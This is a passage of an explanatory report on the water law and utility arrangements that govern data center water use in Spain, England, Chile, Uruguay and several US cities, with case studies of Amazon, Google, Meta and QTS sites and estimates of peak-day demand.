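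A license's conditions can matter as much as the volume it allows. In July 2026, the same authority granted the city of Zaragoza a concession for three wells, with an average flow of 5.454 liters a second in the peak month, January (Confederación Hidrográfica del Ebro, 2026). Amazon's water use would peak in summer, when farmers on the canal irrigate. A monthly limit would protect the farmers better than a yearly one, which Amazon could use up between June and August.

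### Why a pipe from the town matters

A Spanish basin plan can set its own order of priority for water uses, as long as the supply of towns comes first. If the plan sets no order, the Water Act puts irrigation and other farming second, power generation third and other industry fourth. A data center with its own concession falls into the fourth class.

The ranking also matters outside droughts. The state can expropriate any concession, with compensation, for a higher-ranked use, so a data center could lose its water to farmers but not the reverse. A holder can normally lease water only to a user of equal or higher rank, so an irrigator in Aragon normally can't lease water to Amazon as a farmer in the American West might. The ministry can make exceptions in the general interest.

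Town supply, however, includes water for industries that use little water, are in a town and are connected to the municipal network. The table applies the default order strictly to the imaginary river from the earlier examples in a year when it yields 80 units.

| | Demand | Data center with its own concession | Data center counted as town supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Farm | 60 | 50 | 30 |
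| Data center | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The farm loses 20 units because of the connection, although nobody's demand has changed. Minnesota avoids this result because its household category excludes industrial customers of municipal systems.

Priority is less clear-cut in an actual shortage because drought plans spread the cuts, though the plans also tend to favor towns. Under Spain's planning rules, a town's demand counts as met only if the shortfall in any month stays within 10 percent. Irrigation demand counts as met even if farmers lose half their water in one year, as long as losses over longer periods stay within other limits. An irrigator may therefore be the first to lose water even if the statute ranks irrigation above industry.

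Amazon's larger sites probably use too much water to qualify as town supply. In Villanueva de Gállego, a small town near Zaragoza with one Amazon site and two more planned, water use will rise fivefold, according to La Marea's *Los centros de datos de Amazon en Aragón consumirán más energía*. If everyone else's use stays the same, the new sites will take four-fifths of the town's water. The statute sets no numerical limit for low consumption, and a town council that wants the investment has little reason to ask whether the sites qualify. The basin authority could ask if the town needed a larger concession, but it might never get the chance if the town's existing concession had enough unused water.

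Amazon uses a small share of the Ebro basin's water. Its data centers in Aragon used about 68 million liters (55 acre-feet) in 2025, which Amazon (2026) puts at 0.03 percent of the basin's industrial demand. La Marea reports that in about a decade, the company's planned sites would use 755,700 cubic meters (613 acre-feet) a year. That is 11 times as much as in 2025, but still less than 0.4 percent of the basin's industrial demand. The same amount of water would irrigate roughly 110 hectares of corn.

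The estimate may be low. La Marea puts the sites' electricity use at 10,900 gigawatt-hours a year, so the planned volume is about 0.07 liters per kilowatt-hour. Amazon reports a European average WUE of 0.12. If nine-tenths of the electricity went to the computers, the sites would need nearly 1.2 million cubic meters at that average. Aragon's summers are also hotter than those at many of Amazon's other European sites.

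In its *Solicitud modificación Proyecto de Interés General de Aragón*, Amazon asked to change how its first three sites in the region manage water, because hotter outdoor air takes more water to cool. It cited the extreme conditions of 2022 and expected the change to improve water efficiency by up to 10 percent. In April 2025, *The Guardian* reported that Amazon had asked for permission to use 48 percent more water at its three existing sites. A 10 percent efficiency gain would offset only a small part of that increase.

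The regional government supports the expansion and declared it an investment of general interest in May 2024. The declaration speeds up planning but doesn't grant any water, because the Ebro authority answers to the national government. At most, it could help Amazon compete with another factory for water, since the Water Act favors the project of greater public benefit within the same class of use. Amazon also pays for local water projects, though clean water delivered elsewhere doesn't help irrigators on the Canal Imperial. Amazon (2026) lists a pipeline serving 56,000 people in Huesca and a farm runoff project credited with 864 million liters a year, more than all the planned sites would use.

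### English licenses and the duty to supply

Anyone in England who wants to take more than 20 cubic meters of water a day from a river or aquifer generally needs an abstraction license from the Environment Agency. The 100-megawatt site from the earlier examples takes in about 2,400 cubic meters a day. The agency invites objections, and it normally cannot grant a license that would prevent existing license holders from taking the water they are entitled to.

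New licenses in England usually last about 12 years, and many have a "hands-off flow", a river level below which the holder must stop taking water. The Environment Agency fits new licenses around old ones, so new holders often have to stop before older ones do. The result can look a lot like prior appropriation, even though English law has no priority dates.

But farmers can lose that advantage in a severe drought. The Water Resources Act 1991 gives the agency power to restrict spray irrigation during an exceptional shortage of rain. The agency has no similar power over industrial cooling, and normally needs a drought order from the government to restrict it. A potato grower may therefore have to stop irrigating while a data center on the same river keeps evaporating water, unless the data center's license requires it to stop.

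Old licenses are also becoming less secure. From 2028, the agency will be able to change or revoke permanent licenses without compensation to protect the environment, or because the holder has for 12 years used much less water than the license allows. The change could help rivers, but a farmer with an old license has more to lose than a data center company whose new license would expire anyway.

Most data centers would buy water from a water company instead. Each company has to supply homes in its area, but its duty to other customers is weaker. Under the Water Industry Act 1991, it can refuse a supply for non-domestic purposes if the supply would require unreasonable spending on new works or put at risk its ability to serve existing customers and the homes it expects to serve in future. If the company and the customer can't agree, Ofwat, the economic regulator, can decide. In the Hartismere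 area of Suffolk, Essex & Suffolk Water has stopped accepting new non-household demand and doesn't expect to resume until the early 2030s.

The test protects the company's existing customers but does not consider a downstream farmer who holds a separate license. If the company has unused volume in its own license, it can supply a data center without asking the Environment Agency for approval, and the farmer gets no chance to object. Once connected, the data center is also an existing customer, so the company has to protect its supply when the next applicant arrives.

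A connected data center would also be fairly safe in a drought. The government's list of uses that a water company can ban under an ordinary drought order includes washing vehicles, filling swimming pools and cleaning buildings, but not cooling computers. To restrict that use, the water company would need an emergency order or a contract that let it interrupt the supply.

These rules underlie a dispute over Culham in Oxfordshire, which the British government named its first "AI Growth Zone" in January 2025. The plan was to start with 100 megawatts of data center capacity and possibly grow to 500. Culham is in Thames Water's area, which the Environment Agency classifies as seriously short of water, and critics asked why the government had chosen the site. Thames Water plans a large reservoir a few miles away, near Abingdon, but doesn't expect to finish it until about 2040.

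At one liter per kilowatt-hour, the 100-megawatt first phase would use about 2.4 million liters a day, roughly 0.1 percent of what Thames Water supplies. At 500 megawatts, the zone would use 12 million liters a day from a much smaller local network, mostly in the hot weeks when other customers' demand also peaks. The government picked the site before it had a developer, so nobody could test a cooling design against the local supply. How much water the zone may use still appears to be undecided.

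A water company can warn against such a project, but it can't veto planning permission. Its main protection is the power to refuse a supply. If it waits to use that power until the developer has permission and investors, it will be under heavy pressure to find the water.

### Chile's tradable rights

Chile's Water Code of 1981 treats water rights as private property to an unusual degree. The state granted them free and without an end date. Holders could sell them separately from the land and didn't have to use them. Supporters expected trade to move water to more valuable uses, while critics objected that companies could hoard it.

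In 2005, Chile introduced a yearly fee for holders of water rights who hadn't built the works to take their water. A 2022 reform gave priority to drinking water and sanitation, limited new rights to 30 years (normally renewable) and let the water agency extinguish rights that holders leave unused. It left existing rights without an end date, so the older, more valuable rights are still for sale.

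A company can therefore get water from an aquifer closed to new rights. The General Water Directorate, the national water agency, restricted new rights in the Santiago Central aquifer in 2005 and banned them in November 2019. Google's subsidiary Dataluna already held four older groundwater rights, and the agency let it move them to three wells in Cerrillos, a suburb of the capital. The company modeled a maximum flow of 169 liters a second, according to the judgment of the environmental court that later heard the case (Segundo Tribunal Ambiental, 2024). Pumping at that rate for a full year would produce about 4,320 acre-feet, as much as the largest of the 65 facilities in the Pacific Institute's sample withdrew.

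Besides a water right, the project needed an environmental permit. Google submitted an environmental declaration in 2019. This is the shorter of Chile's two procedures, and a company can use it only if it shows that the project won't have significant effects. In August 2019, residents asked for formal public participation, but the authorities rejected their request as late.

### How the water agency changed its mind in a week

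The General Water Directorate was skeptical at first. In August 2019, it told the environmental assessment service that holding a water right didn't excuse the company from studying the effects of pumping. On January 31, 2020, it criticized the company's model for leaving out the aquifer's direct recharge. It also said it couldn't rule out a significant impact from a 60-centimeter drop in the water table, and asked for measures to reduce net pumping.

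The assessment service asked for a clarification, and on February 7 the water agency answered that the effects "would be nonexistent". The agency had found no record since 2007 of anyone paying the non-use fee on the four original rights, so it inferred that the previous holders had been pumping all along and that moving the rights would change nothing. The region's environmental commission approved the project on February 24.

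The inference was weak, because the fee depends on whether a holder has built the works, not on how much water they pump. A farmer who hardly used a working well would owe nothing. The agency admitted that its analysis lacked field data from before the transfer. It also expected the new wells to lower the water level in neighbors' wells, and required monthly monitoring.

The Chilean process lacks the estimate of past consumption that the no-injury rule requires in the western United States. Chilean law does require the agency to check a transfer for harm to others, and Google argued that the agency had already done so. But that check covered the availability of water and other people's rights, not whether the particular project would damage the aquifer over its 28-year life.

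### One resident and the 2024 judgment

In February 2022, while the case was in court, Google told the assessment service that it would replace the cooling towers with air-cooled equipment and stop relying on the wells. The service decided in June that this change needed no new assessment. The municipality of Cerrillos and most of the residents then withdrew their claims, and only one resident, Claudia Fuentes Lizama, continued.

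Google argued that the water claim no longer had a purpose, and that Fuentes had moved to another municipality and had no standing. The court went ahead anyway, because the service's answer about air cooling was not an authorization and did not amend the permit, so the original permit still covered a water-cooled data center. This reading was sensible, because if the last claim had failed, a voluntary promise would have been the main safeguard against pumping 169 liters of groundwater a second.

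On February 26, 2024, the court partially annulled the permit. It found the water agency's opinions contradictory and hypothetical. It acknowledged that no rule then required environmental assessments of this kind to consider climate change. But it held that the precautionary principle required the authorities to examine such a vulnerable aquifer in its worst likely condition. Central Chile had been in drought for more than a decade. The court ordered a new review of the project's effects on the aquifer, including the effects of any change in cooling, and barred construction until that review was complete.

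Reuters' *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024) put the project's cost at $200 million. The judgment didn't cancel Google's water rights or bar data centers from ever pumping from the aquifer. Knobloch's *Potential environmental impact* reported that in September 2024 Google withdrew the original project and announced a new one with air cooling.

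### Google's return to Cerrillos

The new project is going ahead without an environmental assessment. A decree published on January 21, 2026, raised the fuel storage threshold for requiring an assessment from 80 tonnes to 1,000, according to Roa Núñez (2026), in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones*. The decree also exempted power lines of up to 2 kilometers. A day earlier, the assessment service had issued guidance on the common impacts of data centers and when they need an assessment (Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental's *Tiene presente la observancia del criterio de evaluación en el SEIA* (2026)).

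Google returned in June 2026 and asked the service to confirm that its new design was exempt from environmental assessment, and the service agreed on October 16. OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026) describes a 23-hectare site with 63 air-cooling units that consume no water. It would store 695.9 tonnes of diesel, nearly nine times the old limit, and its power line would be 400 meters long. The 44 generators have a combined capacity of 120 megawatts, far above the 3 megawatts at which a power plant needs an assessment, but the service exempted them because they are only for backup.

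Opponents say Google is using a simple inquiry to revive a project that a court had stopped, on the same land and with the same investment. In August, several groups wrote to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, asking it to demand an explanation from Chile. They complained that the service decides such inquiries on the company's evidence alone, without public participation. El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026) reports that in November two of the groups warned a committee of the regional council about noise, heat and the risk of diesel reaching the aquifer. One of them, the community movement Mosacat, asked the regional government to pay for an independent study.

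The new design is much better for other users of the aquifer than the old one. It uses no water for cooling, so even a perfect assessment could not have reduced that use further. The litigation probably contributed to the change, though Google had offered air cooling two years before the judgment.

The rule change could do more damage at the next site. The original Cerrillos project needed an assessment because of its power line, and the reviewers examined the wells only because they were already assessing the project. A company that buys old rights, cools with groundwater and stays below the new limits might now avoid that review. The water agency would still have to approve moving the rights, but its record in Cerrillos gives little reason for confidence. Belaich (2026), in *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile*, counts 36 data centers operating in Chile and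 another 34 planned, most of them on the outskirts of Santiago.

### Uruguay's constitutional priority

In October 2004, almost two-thirds of Uruguayan voters approved a constitutional amendment on water. It makes access to drinking water and sanitation a human right and puts surface water and groundwater in the public domain. Supplying people is the first priority, and only public bodies may provide piped drinking water. The amendment also requires the state to cancel any permit or concession that violates these rules.

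Uruguay's constitution doesn't ban industrial use of water. A company can get permission for a well or a river intake, or buy water from OSE, the national utility. A court would have to decide when a sale to industry puts people's supply at risk, because the constitution sets no threshold.

Google's first plan for a data center in Canelones, next to the capital, Montevideo, would have raised that question. The company expected to use 7.6 million liters of drinking water a day (about 2,250 acre-feet a year) for cooling. The public learned this in 2023, after the researcher Daniel Pena went to court to obtain the figures from the Environment Ministry. That year, a drought nearly emptied Montevideo's main reservoir, OSE mixed brackish estuary water into the supply, and many residents had to buy bottled water.

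Google then made the project smaller and redesigned it with air cooling, so that it would need drinking water mainly for staff. Pulitzer Center's *Google's Neighbors* (2026) puts the site's electricity use at 560 gigawatt-hours a year at peak capacity. If evaporative cooling used one liter per kilowatt-hour, the site would need about 1.5 million liters a day, so the original figure was probably for a much larger campus or for a peak day.

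The constitutional rule may have influenced Google, but no court applied it to the project. The drought and the disclosure of the water figures probably had more effect. If Google had applied in a wet year and the figures had stayed confidential, the ministry would have had to decide alone whether 7.6 million liters a day was compatible with putting people first.

The ministry's later review suggests that its discretion gave neighbors only partial protection. Google's subsidiary submitted its environmental study in October 2023, and the ministry authorized construction about seven months later. According to the Pulitzer Center, the ministry made the company tighten its plan for emergency emissions and challenged its noise measurements. But the study didn't evaluate groundwater, although the aquifer is only 2.5 meters from the site, where the company will store diesel for 27 generators. The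 ministry also postponed the detailed emergency plan and much of the environmental monitoring until the data center is operating. By May 2026, construction was almost complete.

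## Cities and utilities as the supplier

In Spain and England, a data center that connects to a town's water network avoids much of the scrutiny it would otherwise face. The Water Foundation estimates that data centers in the United States get 97 percent of their water this way, so most projects there depend on a city council or utility board agreeing to take them on as customers.

### How a city's right covers a new plant

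A city usually holds its water rights for "municipal use" anywhere in its service area, and municipal use normally includes industry. When the city connects a data center, it doesn't change the purpose, the place of use or the point of diversion, so the state has nothing to review. Idaho's 2026 law on data centers still allows cities to supply them this way.

Many cities also hold more water than they use, because western law lets them plan for growth. In *City and County of Denver v. Sheriff* (1939), the Colorado Supreme Court held that a city acquiring water for its future population was being prudent, not speculating. But in 2007, the court told two districts around Pagosa Springs, which had planned for demand as far ahead as 2100, to justify their planning period and population forecasts with evidence. Oregon goes further and protects cities' rights from forfeiture for non-use.

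These rules make sense for a town that adds a few hundred houses a year, but a single data center contract can take up water reserved for decades of growth.

Suppose the city on the imaginary river has its 1925 right to 30 units but uses only 18, and sells the other 12 to a data center. When the river falls to 80 units, the 1890 farm takes 60 and the city gets 20. That was enough before the sale, but now the city is 10 units short, and its contract with the company helps determine whether households or the data center get less water. People downstream lose water even in a normal year, because the 12 units used to flow past the city and a typical data center would evaporate about 9 of them. A downstream farmer who has relied on that water for thirty years can't protest, because the city is only using its own right.

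The service agreement therefore serves many of the purposes that a permit serves elsewhere. It can specify the yearly volume, the company's daily maximum, the price, who builds the new pipes, and what happens in a drought. But the city negotiates it on behalf of its own customers, and farmers outside the city limits have as little say as those beside Amarillo's well field.

### Why the hottest day sizes the pipes

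A city can have two years of water in its reservoir and still be unable to serve a data center in July, because its treatment plant can clean only so many gallons a day and its tanks even out demand over hours rather than weeks. Engineers therefore size the system for the day of highest demand. The peaking factor is the ratio of demand on that day to demand on an average day. It is 1.5 to 2.5 for ordinary customers taken together, but Han and colleagues collected much higher figures for data centers.

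| Site | Peaking factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers in Phoenix | At least 2.19 | Busiest month was 1.46 times the average, multiplied by a standard 1.5 |
| Part of The Dalles that includes Google | 2.21 | Measured for the whole pressure zone |
| Iowa site that evaporates water only in hot weather | At least 6.45 | Busiest month was 4.30 times the average, multiplied by 1.5 |
| Leesburg, Virginia | About 8 | Planned peak compared with the operator's regional average |
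| Microsoft campus in Wisconsin | Over 30 | 700,000 gallons requested for a peak day, about 23,000 used on an average day |

Sites with the highest factors tend to use little water over the year. If the 100-megawatt site in the earlier examples has cooling towers and a WUE of 1, it takes in 231 million gallons a year and about 1.4 million on the hottest day. With the Leesburg figures (0.14 liters per kilowatt-hour over the year, 1.15 at the peak), it would take in 32 million gallons a year and about 730,000 on the hottest day. Yearly use falls by 86 percent but the peak falls only by about half, so a council that sees only the yearly figure could mistake this site for a small customer.

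Few towns have that much to spare. In the last national survey of treatment plants, from 2006, systems serving between 10,001 and 50,000 people had an average surplus of 840,000 gallons a day. Han and colleagues think the situation is similar or worse today, since utilities mostly add capacity in step with population. A utility may also have promised its surplus to someone else, so it can offer only the smaller of what it can physically deliver and what it hasn't yet committed.

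To estimate the national requirement, Han and colleagues multiplied average daily use by a peaking factor:

$$\text{Peak-day demand} = \beta \times \frac{\text{water used in the period}}{\text{days in the period}}$$

They set β at 4.5 for the whole industry. If water use per unit of computing stays at its 2024 level, data centers would need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity by 2030, depending on how fast the industry grows. For comparison, New York City supplies about 1,000 million gallons a day. If water use per unit of computing instead falls by 10 percent a year, the need drops to 227 to 604 million. Based on 17 water projects, the researchers estimated a cost of $10 million to $40 million for each million gallons a day. That values the new capacity at $7 billion to $58 billion, or $2 billion to $24 billion with the efficiency gains.

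The national results depend heavily on the factor of 4.5. Estimates for northern Virginia as a whole are 3.5 to 3.7, because sites with different equipment don't all peak together, and using 3.6 would lower every national result by a fifth. New campuses often plan for 6 to 8, which would raise the results. The New York comparison is also loose, since Phoenix and Chicago rarely have their hottest day at the same time, and some of the capacity already exists. The cost per million gallons is probably more useful to a town. In Leesburg, the company agreed to pay $25 million for about 640,000 gallons a day, a price close to the top of the range.

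Even with enough money, finding and developing a new water source can take 20 years. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for about 6 million gallons a day, and an official at the water authority replied, "we just don't have the water." In Virginia, according to county records, expanding one data center's supply from 2 million to 8 million gallons a day would limit development in other places that rely on the same authority.

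A company that can't get enough peak water capacity can install dry coolers. Han and colleagues see a hidden drawback in this, because evaporative cooling can cut a site's electricity demand by 25 to 35 percent during summer peaks, when the grid is also strained. Their concern about the grid is reasonable, but a town that can't deliver the water doesn't have the option of supplying more of it to save electricity.

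### From 0.2 to 134 percent of a host's capacity

Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, measured the burden on individual utilities. Their index divides the water a data center evaporates on its peak day by the most its supplier can deliver in a day:

$$\text{WCI} = \frac{W}{K} \times r \times PF$$

*W* is the average daily withdrawal, *K* is the utility's maximum daily delivery, *r* is the share of the water that evaporates, and *PF* is the peaking factor. Among the study's ten American sites, Google's in Henderson, Nevada, had the lowest result, 0.2 percent, and Meta's in Lebanon, Indiana, had the highest, 134 percent. The table converts some of the inputs to millions of gallons a day.

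| Site | Average withdrawal | Share evaporated | Peaking factor | Peak-day evaporation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, Indiana (Meta) | 1.27 | 77% | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Council Bluffs, Iowa (Google) | 3.86 | 72% | 6.5 | 18.0 |
| The Dalles, Oregon (Google) | 1.26 | 78% | 2.21 | 2.2 |
| Memphis, Tennessee (xAI) | 1.00 | 77% | 4.5 (assumed) | 3.5 |
| Henderson, Nevada (Google) | 0.99 | 58% | 2.5 (assumed) | 1.4 |

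Henderson and Lebanon differ mainly in the size of the supplier. Akinade and colleagues compare Henderson's data center with the regional system around Las Vegas, but Lebanon's with a city utility that can deliver about 4.6 million gallons a day. Supplier size also explains why the huge cluster of data centers around Washington, D.C., takes only about 1.9 percent of what the region's three big utilities can deliver.

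The study doesn't fully explain its figure of 134 percent, which compares Meta's future peak withdrawal with Lebanon's present capacity. That peak is the average withdrawal of 1.27 million gallons times 6.3, or 8 million gallons, the full amount that Lebanon has promised Meta for 2031. Meta can't draw the water until the city completes a project that adds 25 million gallons a day. The study's figure falls to 25 percent with the new supply.

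The index also understates the load in one respect, because it leaves out water that a site takes in and later sends to the sewer. The pipes have to deliver that water too, so Meta's share of the new supply is 32 percent. That is a lot for one customer, but the city can supply that much if it finishes the project.

The other results are also rough. Six of the ten peaking factors are assumptions. For Google's site in Council Bluffs, the study uses a factor that Han and colleagues derived from a different data center, in West Des Moines. Using the 2.5 assumed for several other Google sites would lower the burden calculated for Council Bluffs by more than 60 percent. The index is a good way for a town to test an application if the company supplies its own peak figure.

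### The Dalles and Google

Google built its first data center in The Dalles in 2006. By 2012, the company was using 104 million gallons of water a year there. It used 434 million in 2024 and about 550 million in 2025, a rise of 26 percent, according to the *Daily Tidings*' *Google Data Centers Used 40% of The Dalles' Water*. The city's figures appear to count the water it delivers. If 78 percent of the water delivered in 2025 evaporated, as in 2024, the data centers consumed about 430 million gallons that year.

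Data centers rarely take nearly 40 percent of a city's water, even in Oregon. In Hillsboro, a much larger city with many data centers, they take about 1.76 percent, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Data Center Water Use in Hillsboro* (2026).

The main contract dates from 2021, when Google wanted to add two buildings. It committed the city to supplying a certain amount of water each year, according to *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (Ehrlich, 2026). In return, Google agreed to build $28.5 million worth of wells, tanks and pump stations and hand them to the city. Google signed a separate tax agreement the next day, and its data centers now get a 92 percent discount on property taxes. The mayor, Richard Mays, said at the time that the two deals "were closely related", according to council minutes quoted in *The Dalles' mayor called OPB's data center story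 inaccurate* (Ehrlich, 2026).

Google also gave the city part of the groundwater rights it acquired with an old aluminum smelter. *Google's Investment Helps Secure The Dalles' Water Future* (2026) puts them at more than 100 million gallons a year, or about a fifth of what the data centers used in 2025. It also describes a system that stores surplus water underground for dry summers. This storage is probably the most useful part of the deal, since it provides water when the city and the data centers both need the most. But pumping more from this aquifer is risky. The state declared it a critical groundwater area in 1959, and the water level stabilized only after the smelter cut back and closed.

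Residents couldn't judge the deal when the council approved it. City officials had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Google treated its water use as a trade secret, according to OPB (2021), Oregon's public broadcaster. When *The Oregonian* asked for the records, the district attorney ordered the city to release them, but the city sued the newspaper to keep them secret. The council approved the deal unanimously while the case was pending, as Selsky reported in *City OKs Google data centers amid secrecy, water worries*.

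The city settled after 13 months, releasing ten years of water-use figures and agreeing to honor future requests, according to WaterWatch's *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*, a reprint of the newspaper's report. The figures showed that Google's use had tripled since 2017 and reached 355 million gallons in 2021, 29 percent of the city's total. Google paid the city's legal fees. Townsend, a Google executive, told Ehrlich that the company had wanted to protect the physical security of critical assets, although a yearly total would be little help to anyone planning to attack them.

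The secrecy has hurt the city's case for a bigger reservoir. In March 2026, Mays said the position the city had taken "is coming back to haunt us today", according to the Sierra Club's *Data Centers Are Hogging This Town's Water*.

The city gets around 80 percent of its water from the Dog River, a small stream on the slopes of Mount Hood, and stores it in a reservoir surrounded by national forest. It wants to raise the dam and expand the reservoir from 900 to about 3,000 acre-feet by about 2040, at a cost of about $70 million. The U.S. Congress' *Dalles Watershed Development Act* (2025) would give the city 150 acres of the forest to make this easier. The House passed the bill in December 2025, but it still wasn't law in late September 2026, when Hough (2026), in *Action Needed to Stop the HR 655 Mt. Hood Land Grab*, urged readers to oppose it.

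Mays says Google is "really not a factor" in the plan. He says in *Congressman Bentz's Bill to Expand the City of The Dalles Water*, from the congressman's office, that the land transfer would protect water quality and secure the supply for 16,000 residents. His claim about Google has some support, because the city has had plans for a bigger reservoir since 1991. But its 2006 plan considered 1,970 acre-feet, about two-thirds of the present figure, and in 2020 city staff told the U.S. Forest Service that the existing reservoir would be enough for at least another ten years.

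The growth in demand has come almost entirely from Google. Based on the published percentages, everyone else in The Dalles used roughly 870 million gallons in 2021 and about the same in 2025, while Google's use rose by nearly 200 million. The city's 2024 master plan also allows for an unnamed industrial user of about a million gallons a day. Dave Anderson, the retired public works director, says this user isn't Google. If he's right, the city expects a second customer nearly as big as Google was in 2024. Google buys 40 percent of the city's water and shares one reservoir with every other customer, so the city can't plausibly leave Google out when it explains why it needs more water.

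The main issue for the river is whether the federal government reviews the expansion. The city must normally leave at least half a cubic foot per second in the Dog River from August to November, which is generally too little for salmon and steelhead. In 2016, the Confederated Tribes of Warm Springs complained to the Forest Service that the city dries out the upper reaches completely. While the land is federal, the city needs a permit to expand, and the government would first study the effect on fish. That review would not happen if the city owned the land. In WaterWatch's *Coalition Urges Senators Wyden and Merkley to Oppose Public Land Giveaway*, fishing and conservation groups warn that other places across the West could copy the arrangement.

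A broad measure of water scarcity would not reveal this dispute. Akinade and colleagues cite a model in which a 250-megawatt data center puts almost no stress on the river at The Dalles. That is presumably the Columbia, which flows past the city and is much larger than the Dog River.

Residents will also help pay. The master plan lists about $260 million of water projects over 20 years. Ehrlich reports that revenue from Google should cover almost a quarter, with loans and higher rates covering the rest. The plan forecasts that residential rates will rise 99 percent by 2036. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, as old pipes and treatment plants wear out.

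### Tucson refuses Project Blue

Project Blue was a large data center complex, originally linked to Amazon, planned for land just outside Tucson's city limits. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted Tucson to annex the site and supply it, at first with drinking water and later with reclaimed water through a new pipeline. In August 2025, before construction began, the city council unanimously refused, citing the demand for water and electricity in a region that gets seven to ten inches of rain a year, according to Gioino (2026) in *America's data centers are thirsty. Rural towns are paying the price*.

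The city then adopted an ordinance requiring anyone who expects to use more than about 7.4 million gallons a month to submit a conservation plan and get the council's approval. The 100-megawatt site would average 19 million gallons a month at a WUE of 1. At the national average of 0.36, it would average about 7 million and probably exceed the threshold in summer. A dry-cooled site would avoid the ordinance.

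The refusal didn't stop Project Blue. Beale bought the land from Pima County and redesigned the complex around air cooling, so it would need very little water. Amazon withdrew, and Beale kept building while looking for new partners. The council largely succeeded if its goal was to protect Tucson's water, but residents who wanted no data center still have one under construction nearby.

### Missing meters and a water truck

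In spring 2026, a resident asked a city employee whether the water used to control dust at the Project Blue site came from Tucson. A contractor, Ames Construction, had obtained a construction meter inside the city's service area and hauled Tucson water across the boundary to the site, Gioino reports. The city manager demanded that Beale replace the two acre-feet it had used. Beale said the city had issued a permit for temporary water in the usual way. A city spokesman answered that the document was only an application for a meter, and that the contractor hadn't disclosed where the water was going.

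Two acre-feet is about what six Arizona homes use in a year, so the loss to Tucson was trivial. But the city had refused to supply the project, and its controls didn't catch that it was supplying it anyway. Building in the desert takes some water to control dust, even for a data center that will use almost none once it is running. The county cited Beale for letting dust blow across its property line the same week that Gioino wrote.

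The amounts were larger in Fayette County, Georgia, where QTS, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, is building a 615-acre campus. After residents of a nearby subdivision complained about low water pressure, the county's water utility found two large connections to the site that it wasn't billing. It had no record of installing one, and the other wasn't linked to QTS's account. QTS had used more than 29 million gallons.

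The county blamed the second problem on its switch to smart meters and charged QTS $147,474, which the company paid. The county says it applied a construction rate of $6.46 per 1,000 gallons, twice the normal price. At that rate, the payment covers only about 22.8 million gallons, so either the reported total is too high or QTS got some of the water for less. QTS calls any suggestion of improper use "categorically false".

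It is less clear whether QTS caused the low pressure. The county points out that the company uses less than 1 percent of the system's production. This is right on average, since 29 million gallons over a year is about 80,000 a day out of 17.3 million. But pressure in one neighborhood depends on how fast a customer draws from the nearby main at a given hour. The county itself wrote to QTS that the company's use "significantly exceeds the peak volume originally approved", so the residents may have been right too.

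The county sent that letter in May 2025. The public learned of it a year later, when a local lawyer, James Clifton, got it through a records request and posted it on Facebook. The county's water director said she hadn't fined QTS because it was the utility's largest customer and the relationship required partnership. QTS says the finished campus will use about as much water as four households, but construction will last another three to five years. A contract that covered only cooling would leave out most of the water this project uses. In 2025, state officials also found 40 wells without permits at QTS's site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa.

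### What a utility may refuse

Inside its service area, an American public utility generally has to serve anyone who pays and follows its rules, and it can't discriminate unreasonably between similar customers. It can refuse if it doesn't have enough water or capacity. In *Swanson v. Marin Municipal Water District* (1976), a California appeals court let a district stop new connections because of a threatened shortage, before its water had run out.

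Cities have more freedom outside their boundaries, where contracts usually govern service. In *Robinson v. City of Boulder* (1976), the Colorado Supreme Court limited that freedom, holding that Boulder couldn't deny water to an outside area where it acted as the utility just to slow growth. The court overruled part of that decision in 1986. Tucson probably faced little legal risk in refusing to annex the Project Blue site, since a developer normally has no right to make a city annex its land.

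A utility that wants to turn away a data center that would use a lot of water is therefore safer with a rule about water use than with a rule about data centers. Anderson and Stellato describe such a rule in Aurora, a city near Denver, where a guide for large users sets efficiency requirements and bars delivery to the applicants that use the most water least efficiently. A bottling plant faces the same test as a data center, so a rejected company would find it hard to claim that the city had singled out its industry.

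Aurora Water also says in the guide that it "will be open to conversations" with developers whose conservation measures might move them into an allowable category. Anderson and Stellato see this as a sign of the pressure on local utilities. It could equally be how the rule is meant to work, because a company that switches from cooling towers to dry coolers has done what the city wanted. The risk is that the city makes an exception for one large taxpayer and then has to justify refusing one to the next applicant.

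Efficiency alone wouldn't protect Aurora's pipes on the hottest days. West Des Moines Water Works in Iowa, which had served data centers for years, addressed peak demand more directly in 2022, when it said it would consider new ones only if they could "significantly reduce peak water usage" from current levels. That policy is easier to challenge than Aurora's because it names one industry, but the utility can defend it with its own meter readings, which show that its existing data center had a far higher summer peak, relative to its average, than any other large customer.

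## Public disclosure of water use

West Des Moines could write a rule about peak demand because its utility had years of meter readings from data centers. A town considering its first data center has to rely on the company's forecasts, which residents often can't see until after the council has voted. In 2026, Utah, California and New Jersey passed laws that require operators to report their water use. The European Union has had a reporting scheme since 2024.

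### The figures a council needs

Before approving a data center, a council needs to know where the water will come from, how much the site will take in a year and on its hottest day, and how much it will send back. It also needs to know the type of cooling, so that an engineer can check whether the other figures are plausible. Once the site opens, meter readings can show whether the forecasts were right.

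The forecasts for Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, show why a yearly total isn't enough. The table uses the figures for the later phases from Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Data Centers Could Use 8.4 Million Gallons of Water Per Year* (2025). It treats the daily wastewater figure as a peak because that amount, discharged every day, would exceed the yearly figure.

| Gallons | Peak day | Year |
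|---|---|---|
| Taken in | 702,000 | 8.4 million |
| Returned as wastewater | 243,000 | about 6 million |
| Consumed | 459,000 | about 2.4 million |
| Share consumed | 65% | 29% |

Someone who saw only the yearly figures would conclude that the campus returns most of its water, but on the hottest day it would lose about two-thirds. Seeing both the daily and yearly figures can also confuse people. One reader commented that the numbers couldn't be right because the daily figure multiplied by 365 was far more than the yearly one. Knowing the cooling type would have explained the difference.

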